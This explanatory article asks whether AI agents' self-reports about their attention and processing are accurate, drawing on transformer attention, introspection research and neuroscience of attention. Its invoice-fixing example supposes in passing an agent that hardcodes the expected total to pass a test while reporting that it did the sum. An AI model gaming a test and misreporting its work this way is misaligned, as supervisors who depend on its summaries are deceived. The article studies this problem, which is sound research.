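# Whether AI agents report their own attention and processing accurately

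## What a self-report claims and how it can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is such a model working on a task over many steps. The software around it supplies documents, error messages and the results of earlier commands, and carries out the new commands that the model writes. These agents write code, search the web and run experiments. They also produce self-reports, which are statements by a system about its own internal state, processing or actions, such as what it looked at, how it reached a result and which steps it took. People who supervise agents rely on self-reports because reading a summary takes far less time than retracing everything the agent read and did. It therefore matters whether a report is true, and also whether the state it describes is what led the agent to make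 it.

Suppose an agent is fixing a program that adds up invoices. A test fails, and the error message gives the expected total and the total the program produced. The agent adds the invoices itself, changes a line of code and finishes by writing, "I focused on the error message and carried the one."

That sentence contains several claims. "Focused" is a claim about selection, that the model favoured the message over the code, the instructions and the invoices for further processing. Most readers will also hear a claim about influence, that without the message the agent would have changed some other line. "Carried the one" describes the column-by-column addition taught in schools. The sentence also presupposes that the agent read the message and did the sum, rather than, say, copying the expected total into the code so that the test would pass.

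Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The agent may have read the message but made the change it would have made anyway. It may have got the sum right without carrying. So each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer reads the vector at each token position and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within each layer, several attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a second component then processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes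 along the way are called its activations.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how readily it picks an unlikely one. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next.

When the agent writes "I focused", its earlier work can influence the sentence in two ways. First, the model processes the text of the invoices, the message and the finished fix again, much as an outside reader would. Second, attention heads at the current position draw on activations from earlier positions, including activations that were never expressed in words. A head in layer 20 can draw only on what earlier positions held as they entered layer 20, so lower layers can't later use what the top layers worked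 out unless it came out as a token. The architecture still allows a report to depend on the model's own past states, though a given report may not.

### Three things called attention

In psychology and in everyday speech, attention means selection, the favouring of some representations over others for further processing. In a transformer the word names a piece of arithmetic. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

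$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

The query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v* are vectors of *d* numbers that the head computes from the residual stream. The attention weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a reader might take them for shares of the model's interest.

That reading runs into trouble quickly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, hence more than a thousand sets of weights for every token it generates, and nothing settles which of them "the model's attention" would be. Besides, each weight multiplies a value vector, and that vector may be tiny or may point against the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define a token's contribution to the output *o* of a layer as

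$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where ṽ is the value vector after the head's final projection. Take two tokens whose vectors point the same way. The first has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1; the second has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. They add 0.08 and 0.40 to the output, so the token with a quarter of the weight supplies five times as much.

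In real models, a token's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained about 45% of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first, but under 6% once they included the first token. The first token is an attention sink, a position that gets a lot of attention weight although it carries almost no meaning. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several families of vision-language models, sink tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the size of the output. In Gemma-4, the same pattern of weights did affect the output because the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, so no fixed discount on sink weights would be right for every model.

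Influence is the change in an output when someone removes or alters a piece of input or an internal state. Contribution to one layer does not measure it, since later layers can amplify or suppress what that layer added. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the value vector of the first token, the attention sink, towards zero, Llama's predictions got steadily worse. They attribute this to the sink cancelling noise from the many small weights on other tokens. So this near-meaningless token does influence the output, but a person would hardly report that kind of influence as "I focused on it".

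"I focused on the error message" conveys very little if it is a claim about attention weights. If it means that the message influenced what the agent did, it can be tested by deleting the message and running the agent again. Selection is harder to identify in a network, because attention heads at many layers and the components between them all affect which information is passed on.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

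Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a definition of introspective awareness that other studies now use, including *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) defines a model as demonstrating introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria.

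The first is accuracy: the description has to be correct. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails here.

A self-report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model. The statement is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned to say it in training and did not inspect its own architecture. A network with a different design would presumably say the same thing after the same training, and the statement would then be false. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the distinction to behaviour, since a self-report may match what a model does but have a different cause from the behaviour. It proposes a test, tried on 32 pairs of fine-tuned models, that measures whether the report and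 the behaviour depend on the same internal mechanism.

Internality requires a model's internal state to influence its report within the network, rather than through text the model has already written. A jailbroken model, one manipulated into ignoring its safety training, may infer that it has been jailbroken from its odd replies earlier in the conversation. This inference can be correct and depends on the model's condition, but anyone with the transcript could make it. The same is true of an agent that writes out its addition digit by digit and then reports that it carried the one. This isn't a problem for a supervisor, who can check the written sum, but the report is not evidence of introspection.

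The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that the report derive from an internal representation of the state as a state of the system. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to say "love". The model might begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of the stimulation. Before producing that word, it would have had no internal representation of itself as thinking about love. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion, and it is disputed whether an accurate report needs such a representation.

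The definition allows for degrees. A system could satisfy it for one kind of state and in one setting, and fail elsewhere.

### Privileged access and confabulation

A self-report may draw on privileged access, which is information about a system's own states that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. It may also be a confabulation, which is a plausible self-report made up without access to the state described. Both ideas are older than language models, and the classic evidence on them comes from people.

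*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody named position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such sets of cues, memorising the word pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", the students said that the brand was well known or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, which nearly all of them could still recall.

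Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering the process. If so, an outsider with the same general beliefs should do just as well. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The subjects rated her and then stated how much each fact had affected their ratings. These statements correlated .94 with the true effects for ratings of intelligence, but −.31 for ratings of liking. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions about such facts. Their answers correlated .98 with the true effects for intelligence and were about as wrong as the subjects' statements for the other ratings. A report can therefore be highly accurate without privileged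 access. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as awareness only where it is more accurate than the observers' answers.

Critics have challenged both the experiments and the conclusions people draw from them. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some subjects may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), by John Adair and Barry Spinner, argues that the data do not hold up once the cues that told subjects what to answer are analysed, and that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case concerns knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection would be directed at the deciding itself. The same distinction applies to the invoice agent, since what influenced a fix and how the model computed it are separate claims. Nisbett and Wilson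 also thought that people do know the focus of their attention at any given moment, and were sceptical about their knowledge of processes and causes. On their view, a person who says "I focused on the error message" may well know it, but has much less basis for saying "that is why I changed line 12".

For AI systems, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on him, and correctly announces a fever. His temperature caused the report, but everyone else in the room could read the thermometer too. The experiment had the same structure. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence and then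 judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered high, and when told to write a factual one, they answered low, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than another model's. The experiments date from June 2025 and the models had no special training for the task, so the results don't rule out better performance by later models.

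### What can serve as ground truth

A conversation alone cannot show which kind of report one is getting. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their own minds. A person who had just added two numbers might write "I carried the one", so a model trained to continue human text may write the same phrase, whatever happened inside it. Its answers to follow-up questions draw on the same training. Denials are no more informative, because the developer's later training affects them too. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, while variants of them that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. To check a self-report, one needs a fact about the system established by other means.

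Experimenters can check a self-report by planting a fact for the model to report. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector that represents a known concept to the model's activations, then asks the model what it notices. Lindsey made a vector for text in capitals by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt written in capitals. The experimenter knows the right answer, and the text the model reads does not contain it. Some Claude models name the planted concept some of the time. The method only checks whether the model names the right concept. When Claude Opus 4.1 described an injected pattern as "overly intense", the experimenter had nothing to compare that description with. The setting is also unlike anything the models encounter in ordinary use.

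To check a claim about what influenced an agent, one can use ablation, which means removing a component or a piece of input to see what depends on it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) scores models' explanations against the results of input ablation and of activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces activations from one run with those from another and sees what changes. For the invoice agent, one would run the task many times with and without the error message, because sampling makes single runs noisy, and compare the fixes. Ablation can mislead when information is redundant. If the test file also contains the expected total, removing the message may change nothing, even if the agent used the message when it was there.

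A third way to check a self-report is to compare it with measured behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. It compared which sentence each of 21 open models gave the higher probability with which one the model picked when asked which was grammatical. The two agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The study also included a control worth copying. A model's answers might track its own probabilities merely because similar models behave alike, so the study also compared very similar models, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models.

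Tests of whether a model can report its internal states need a control that sees only the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tasks in which a model predicts labels that researchers had computed from its activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better. A model could therefore predict such labels correctly from the prompt alone, without access to its internal states.

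The best evidence of what an agent did is usually the action log, in which the surrounding software records every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Checking the log requires no access to the agent's neural network. The log can show whether the agent ran the test before declaring it fixed, but not whether anything the agent opened affected the outcome. It also can't show whether the agent "focused" on something, because that requires an account of what it would mean for one representation in the network to dominate the others.

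## Attention as competition between representations

According to neuroscientists, representations of different objects interfere with one another in the brain, and a further signal helps one of them dominate. Much of the evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in the visual system. Global workspace theory extends the idea from vision to speech, which makes it relevant to self-reports. Inputs also compete inside a transformer's attention heads, but this only partly resembles competition in the brain.

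### Biased competition

Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, propose that attention emerges from many neural mechanisms, all of which resolve competition. They start from two facts about people who see a brief flash of letters and have to name only the black ones. Each extra black letter makes the others harder to name, so capacity is limited. Extra letters in another colour make almost no difference, so people can filter out irrelevant letters. They also point out that two objects interfere with each other about equally whether they are close together or far apart, at least when the rest of the visual field is empty. This counts against a popular explanation that attention works like a spotlight, brightening one region of the field.

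A visual neuron's receptive field is the region in which a stimulus can change its firing. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a typical field near the centre of gaze spans about 0.2 degrees. In V4, further along, it spans about 3 degrees, and in the last area of the object-recognition pathway about 25 degrees. A field that large usually contains several objects, but the neuron has only one firing rate. If a colour-sensitive neuron added up everything in its field, the same rate might mean one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. Objects in the same field therefore compete in the sense that each added object reduces what the neuron's firing conveys about the others.

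Two kinds of bias can settle the competition between representations. Bottom-up bias comes from the stimulus: an odd item among identical ones, a sudden appearance, or something new has an advantage whatever the person is doing. Top-down bias comes from the task. Desimone and Duncan propose that working memory holds a short-term description of what is needed, called the attentional template, and that inputs matching it gain an advantage. The template can specify a colour, a shape or a place. Search is slow when the distractors resemble the target, because they also match the template and gain an advantage from it. The task doesn't always prevail. For example, people sometimes notice their own name across a noisy room while attending to something else.

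Desimone and Duncan describe recordings by Chelazzi and colleagues that show the timing of this sequence. A monkey saw a picture, held it in memory briefly, and then moved its eyes to the matching picture in a pair. The experimenters chose the pictures so that one drove the recorded neuron strongly and the other hardly at all. At first the neuron fired to the pair regardless of which picture was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, and about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, its firing fell if the target was the picture that hardly drove it. Neurons tuned to the remembered picture had also been firing faster during the delay before the pair appeared, as one would expect of a template.

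### Two bars in one receptive field

Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured how far attention shifts the outcome. They placed two coloured bars inside the receptive field of a neuron and compared its response to the pair with its response to each bar alone. One V4 neuron fired about 11.8 times a second to a green bar and 4.5 times to a yellow one. Shown both, it fired 5.3 times. The second bar had added input, yet the response went down. Across the neurons, the response to a pair was close to a weighted average:

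$$\text{pair} = w \cdot \text{probe} + (1-w) \cdot \text{reference} + \text{offset}$$

The reference is the first bar, the probe is the one added to it, and *w* is the probe's share of control over the neuron.

In the main experiment the monkeys watched one location for a diamond shape and ignored diamonds elsewhere. When they attended outside the receptive field, *w* was 0.55 across all V4 pairs, so the two bars had roughly equal control. With the same stimuli on the screen, *w* rose to 0.74 when they attended to the probe and fell to 0.34 when they attended to the reference. Among pairs where attention had a statistically significant effect, the probe had 83% of the control when the monkeys attended to it and 21% when they attended to the reference.

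So the unattended bar loses only some of its influence, even in the neurons that show the effect most clearly. In a quarter of the V4 pairs, adding the probe changed the neuron's response but attending to the reference had no detectable effect. Averages can also hide what happens on a single trial. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* presents data suggesting that a neuron switches between responding to one stimulus and the other. Over many trials, such a neuron's response would look like a weighted average, even though one stimulus controlled it at any given moment. The study concludes that accounts of biased competition need to allow for this alternation.

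Attention helps to manage competition between representations, but attended items still compete with each other. According to *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources*, an attended item produced a weaker signal in human V4 when people also attended to its two neighbours than when they ignored the neighbours. Attention gives an item no advantage over its neighbours if it boosts them all equally.

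### The normalization formula

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, gave this competition a mathematical form. They built on an older idea called normalization, in which each neuron's response is its own input divided by a common factor. That factor typically includes the summed activity of a pool of neurons, and Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, consider the operation a promising candidate for one that the brain repeats across many regions. With attention included, the model is

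$$R(x,\theta) = \left| \frac{A(x,\theta)\,E(x,\theta)}{S(x,\theta)+\sigma} \right|_T, \qquad S = s * (A\,E)$$

*R* is the firing rate of the neuron whose receptive field is centred at *x* and which responds most to orientation θ. The stimulus drive *E* is what the stimulus would produce in that neuron without suppression or attention. The attention field *A* multiplies this drive by 1 where attention has no effect and by more than 1 where the subject is attending. The suppressive drive *S* averages the multiplied drives over a range of positions and orientations through convolution with *s*. The constant σ limits the response to weak stimuli, and the bars with the subscript *T* mean that the neuron fires only to the extent that the result exceeds a threshold. A brain-imaging study, *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, also applies the attention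 term to both the stimulus drive and the suppressive drive, but without the threshold.

In an invented example, one group of neurons responds to a red bar and an equal group responds to a green bar. Each bar gives its own group a drive of 10 and the other group none. Suppression is the average of the two groups' drives, σ is 1 and the threshold is zero. The red bar alone gives the red group a response of 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67. Adding the green bar lowers that to 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91. If attention triples the drive from the red bar, the response rises to 30/(20 + 1), or 1.43. If attention triples the drive from the green bar instead, the red group's response drops to 10/(20 + 1), or 0.48, although its own drive has not changed.

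Reynolds and Heeger argue that one formula can account for findings that had seemed to support rival theories. In some experiments attention multiplied a neuron's response, in others it acted like an increase in the contrast of the stimulus, and in others it lowered firing. Their model produces each pattern, depending on the size of the stimulus and the spread of the attention field. That flexibility makes the model harder to test, because experimenters have rarely had full control over how widely a subject spreads attention. The model also doesn't specify which neural circuits carry out the division in its formula.

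### From competition to report

A stimulus can win the competition in V4 without the person being able to talk about it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel without awareness, plus a global workspace through which they share information. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a neuronal version of this theory. Dehaene and Naccache summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on research into the Claude models.

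The workspace has a limited capacity, so contents compete to enter. A faint or very brief stimulus sets off a wave of activity in specialised circuits, but the wave soon dies out. If a stimulus crosses the threshold, the activity suddenly strengthens about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, sustains itself and spreads through the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. When a stimulus is presented exactly at the threshold, ignition can occur on some trials and not on others, with little in between. After ignition, neurons with long-range connections broadcast the selected content to the other processors, including those that produce speech, so the person can say what they saw.

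Two well-known effects support the idea of a bottleneck. The first is inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Many people who count the passes in a film of a basketball game miss a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. According to the theory, the counting task occupies the workspace, so the gorilla never enters it. The second effect is the psychological refractory period. When two signals that each require a response come close together, the second response is delayed, often by hundreds of milliseconds. On the same account, the second signal has to wait until the first has been dealt with.

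Neither effect proves the theory. A viewer might see the gorilla and immediately forget it, and a bottleneck in choosing responses would delay the second response even if the person perceived both signals on time. Dehaene and Naccache also helped create the theory they describe. Some of these disputes matter less for self-reports than for consciousness, because the viewer can't describe the gorilla whether they never saw it or immediately forgot it.

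The theory implies that a person cannot describe the contents that lost the competition, at least not by drawing on the brain's representation of them. Those contents may still have affected what the person did. Desimone and Duncan cite evidence that objects people have been told to ignore often partly activate a response. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings and denied that position mattered would fit this pattern, although Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did not measure what entered a workspace.

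A representation's entry into the workspace doesn't guarantee that every report about it is true. A person whose workspace contains a representation of the gorilla can say "there's a gorilla". To say "I was attending to the gorilla", they also need information about their own attention, which a broadcast of the gorilla's shape and position does not contain. Dehaene and Naccache treat self-monitoring as a property separate from global availability.

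### Competition in a transformer

The attention formula given earlier for one position can cover all positions at once if the queries, keys and values form the rows of three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The product *QKᵀ* compares every query with every key, and a larger number means a closer match. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more dimensions. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row. In a language model, a mask removes later positions, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

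Suppose three earlier tokens, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. If C's score rises to 2, the total becomes 17.50.

| Token | First score | First weight | New score | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.42 |

A's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42 although its own score hasn't changed. If the values are single numbers, 3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C, the head's output falls from about 1.7 to 0.

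This is close to what happened to the red group of neurons. In both cases, strengthening one input weakens the others because they share a denominator. The query also resembles an attentional template, since it favours the inputs that match it. It depends on the residual stream, into which earlier layers may have copied the user's instructions. As with a crowded receptive field, a head has only one output vector of fixed length for each position, and the more values it mixes together, the harder it becomes to tell what each one contributed.

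Unlike the softmax formula, the normalization formula includes a constant, σ, which allows a group of neurons to all stay nearly silent when their input is weak. Softmax weights have to add up to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant. In that case, an attention sink, such as the first token in Llama, can take up the surplus weight.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The largest difference is the number of competitions. Every head in a layer runs its own at every position, and a token that gets almost no weight in one head may get most of the weight in another. No step within a layer picks one winner for the whole network. A token with a low weight is still processed, because the layer's second component works on every position. Tokens compete only for influence on a single later position through a single head.

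Content that loses the competition is also easier to recover in a transformer than in the brain. In the brain, a stimulus that fails to ignite leaves a trace that soon fades, but a transformer's activations at earlier positions stay available to later queries for as long as the text remains in the model's context. If the invoice agent didn't attend to an instruction while fixing the code and someone later asks about it, the agent can probably quote it word for word. A person who missed the gorilla can't recall it in this way. An agent's accurate description of some content is therefore weak evidence that the content was selected when the agent did the work.

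Ignition raises a further problem, because the brain sustains it through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information up through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference, but mention two things that may reduce it. Successive layers can carry out successive steps of a computation, much as a recurrent network does over successive moments. The model also takes each token it generates as input before producing the next, so an agent that writes thousands of tokens has a real loop.

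*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, scores models against six markers of a workspace. Its ratings for the underlying models are based on the standard transformer design, since developers don't publish the internals. For a bare GPT or Claude model, it finds partial evidence of a shared state and of selection, which it describes as distributed and soft, with no coordinator that suppresses the losing representations. It finds weak evidence of a capacity limit, and rates both goal-directed selection and persistence beyond the current episode as absent. The rating for goal-directed selection seems too strict, because the preprint's own definition allows an implicit goal, and instructions in a prompt can change which tokens match a query. The ratings are higher when the model has tools and a memory, as an agent does.

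### Whether this is attention in the psychological sense

The argument for using the word "attention" for transformers is functional. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review of human attention and transformers, notes that both select among contextual information. A transformer head gives more weight to inputs that match the current position's query and less to others, which can change what the model writes. This selection is only partial, but that is a poor reason to reject the word, because selection in the V4 neurons was partial too. An unattended bar kept about a fifth of the control over a neuron, which is similar to a token having a weight of 0.2.

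The same review lists the differences as capacity limits, the pathways that attention takes and the role of intention. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) discusses two philosophers' accounts of what kind of thing attention is. Christopher Mole holds that attention is a way of doing something, as haste is. Roughly, a person does a task attentively when all the mental resources that could serve it are serving it. Sebastian Watzl describes attention as a structure of priorities that puts some contents at the centre of the stream of consciousness and others at the edge. On either account, attention belongs to the whole subject, so a single attention head cannot attend, and neither can a single neuron.

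Desimone and Duncan's theory supports the same conclusion, since it describes attention as emerging from many mechanisms. A transformer head is then better compared to a local circuit in V4. Softmax is a plausible part of attention, but not all of it. Whether a language-model agent attends to anything remains an open question. A trained network may develop a bottleneck that its architecture doesn't impose, and the study of Claude that prompted Dehaene and Naccache's commentary reports signs of one. The invoice agent focused on the error message in the psychological sense only if the message's content took priority across much of the processing that led to the fix.

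## The attention schema: a model of one's own attention

The attention schema theory is an account of where people get the information they need to report on their own attention, as when they say "I focused on the error message." Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues first proposed it in 2011. They hold that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, uses it to control attention, and draws on it when a person reports being aware of something. The theory is mainly about consciousness, but it also predicts which parts of a self-report are likely to be accurate. Several groups have tested parts of it in artificial neural networks.

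### The argument from control

Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, starts from the control engineering principle that a system should have a model of whatever it controls. To move an arm, the brain uses an arm schema, which is information about the arm's shape, joints and inertia, and about how it will respond to commands. The brain generates much of this information itself, which is why the schema can persist after an amputation as a phantom limb.

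The brain also has to control attention. Attention can spread or narrow, move from place to place, and turn from a sound to a memory, so it has many more degrees of freedom than an arm. The brain should therefore have a model of attention, called the attention schema. Graziano uses "attention" to mean selection, as in biased competition.

The schema describes a person's attention but not the object they are attending to. When someone attends to a hamburger, the visual system represents the burger's colour and texture, while the schema represents how wide and intense the person's attention is, whether something is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and decisions. Part of this information can reach thought, and part of that can reach speech. In the sentence "I am aware of the hamburger", the schema supplies the information behind "am aware of", and other models supply the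 rest.

The weak step in this argument is inferring that the brain has a model of its own attention because one would be useful. Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, consider it almost certain that the brain has such a model, because attention is complex and the brain has to control it. They add that a model of attention helps to predict behaviour. For example, someone on safari who notices a lion paying close attention to them should get back in the car. But some controllers work without a model. A simple thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature without representing how the room will respond. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the brain has an attention schema.

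### What the theory predicts about reports

A model used for control has to be right often enough to be useful, but it can leave a lot out. The arm schema, for example, has no information about where individual muscles attach. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (Graziano, 2019) illustrates this for the attention schema by taking a textbook description of attention and removing everything the brain doesn't need to know, such as neurons, inhibition and the brain regions involved. The remaining description is of something inside the person that can take hold of an apple or a thought, make it vivid, and let the person react to it and remember it. According to the theory, people are describing this when they talk about awareness, and they don't mention competing signals because the schema has no information about them.

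So reports of awareness should usually match what a person is attending to, but they should sometimes be wrong, just as the arm schema sometimes registers an arm in the wrong place. Reports should also misdescribe how attention works, even when they correctly identify what it is on. Someone who says "my mind went straight to the message" may be right about the message, although nothing in the brain moved toward it. Such a report could be grounded in the person's attention, and could even rest on privileged access, yet still misdescribe the process. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know what they are attending to but have little knowledge of the processes behind their responses.

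The theory also allows for states that a person can't report at all. The pattern of blood flow in the brain changes constantly, but as far as anyone knows the brain builds no model of it that thought can use. People can learn about their blood flow from a book or a scan, but not by introspection.

### Attention to cues that people do not notice

If awareness is the brain's model of attention, people should be able to attend to something without being aware of it, but they should control that attention less well. *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) reports three experiments that tested this prediction.

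In the first, 75 people looked at the centre of a screen while a white spot, the cue, flashed for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right. On a third of the trials there was no cue. A ring then appeared on each side, either immediately, which usually hid the cue, or 50 milliseconds later, in which case people usually saw it. Next, a slightly tilted line appeared on one side, and people pressed a key to show which way it tilted. If the cue had drawn their attention, they should have responded faster when the line was on the same side as the cue, so Webb and colleagues used the difference in response times to measure attention. At the end of each trial, people answered whether they had seen the cue. They said yes on 80% of the trials with delayed rings, 30% of those with immediate rings, and 11% of those with no cue.

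The cue drew attention in both conditions, with no significant difference in the overall amount. When people could see the cue, their attention to it stayed fairly constant from 165 to 590 milliseconds after it appeared. When the rings hid the cue, attention rose and fell over the same period, and at 270 milliseconds it was stronger than for a visible cue. The pattern was almost the same in the trials where people's answers confirmed that they had or hadn't seen the cue.

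The second experiment, with 75 new people, left out the final question, so the cue was now irrelevant to the task. People tend to suppress attention to an irrelevant flash shortly after it draws their attention, an effect called inhibition of return. The suppression appeared at 485 milliseconds for the visible cue but not for the hidden one. In the third experiment, 26 people saw single-pixel cues close to the limit of visibility. The cue's contrast affected attention more when people were certain they had not seen the cue than when they were certain they had.

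These results match the theory's predictions, although Webb and colleagues stress that the results don't prove it. The statistical evidence is modest, with p-values of .02 or .03 for the main interactions. In the first two experiments, each person did trials at only one of the five delays, so the curves over time compare different groups of 15 people. A simpler explanation would be that people who see a cue can decide what to do about it. Webb and colleagues reply that inhibition of return is usually automatic, and that the 50 milliseconds allowed in the third experiment is too short for a decision.

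Other researchers disagree about how attention and awareness are related. In *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020) used the same kind of masking to vary how visible a target was, and also varied whether the target or a distractor captured attention through its unique colour. As their title indicates, they treat the two as independent, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of awareness on fast, stimulus-driven attention.

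Morales and colleagues raised a different problem with a brain-imaging study from Graziano's laboratory, which linked awareness to networks around the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain. They argued that the study had not properly matched attention between the aware and unaware conditions. Graziano (2018) replies in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* that experimenters can match attention roughly and that any remaining imbalance probably doesn't explain the result. But if attention behaves differently without awareness, as his theory predicts, such an experiment can achieve only a rough match.

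Less controversially, many experiments have found that a stimulus can draw a person's attention even when the person denies having seen it. This finding matters most for self-reports, because it means a sincere "I wasn't paying attention to that" can be false.

### Reports of one's own eye movements

People are also poor at reporting where they have looked. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018), in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, relied on people's tendency to look at an object that appears suddenly, even if it is irrelevant to their task. Participants reported only about a quarter of these errors. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to notice an error if their eyes had stayed on the distractor for longer, but not if they had given it more attention.

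*In pursuit of saccade awareness* reports that participants had some voluntary control over the small jumps their eyes made to catch up with a moving object, but little awareness of them. It also reviews earlier work on memory for fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. People sometimes confused their own fixations with someone else's, or remembered fixations that had never happened. Awareness remained low even when experimenters showed people their gaze as it moved.

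This evidence bears on the attention schema only indirectly, because people can attend to something without looking at it. A useful model of attention may be able to omit eye movements, just as a useful model of the body can omit muscle attachments. If so, the results are compatible with the theory, but accurate reports of eye movements would have been compatible with it too. The results are still a reason to be cautious about any report of the form "I looked at this and then at that", since people are often wrong about their own eye movements, the plainest physical sign of their attention.

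### Catching a ball with a map of one's own attention

Experimenters can remove an attention schema from an artificial network and leave everything else in place, which they can't do with a human brain. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) did this using a simple video game in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*.

The agent saw a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball fell from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent had to catch it with a paddle three pixels wide. A window of 3 by 3 pixels served as the agent's attention and was free of noise. Outside the window, every pixel without the ball had a 50% chance of turning black at each step, which made that part of the grid useless for finding the ball. The window started over the ball, and the agent could then move it one pixel per step in any direction. The agent gained half a point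 for each step on which the window contained the ball and lost half a point otherwise. It also gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss.

The schema was a second grid that showed where the window was. It contained no predictions and no information about the ball, so the agent had to learn what the window did. With this grid, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the grid after training, performance fell sharply. An agent that never had the grid learned the game less well.

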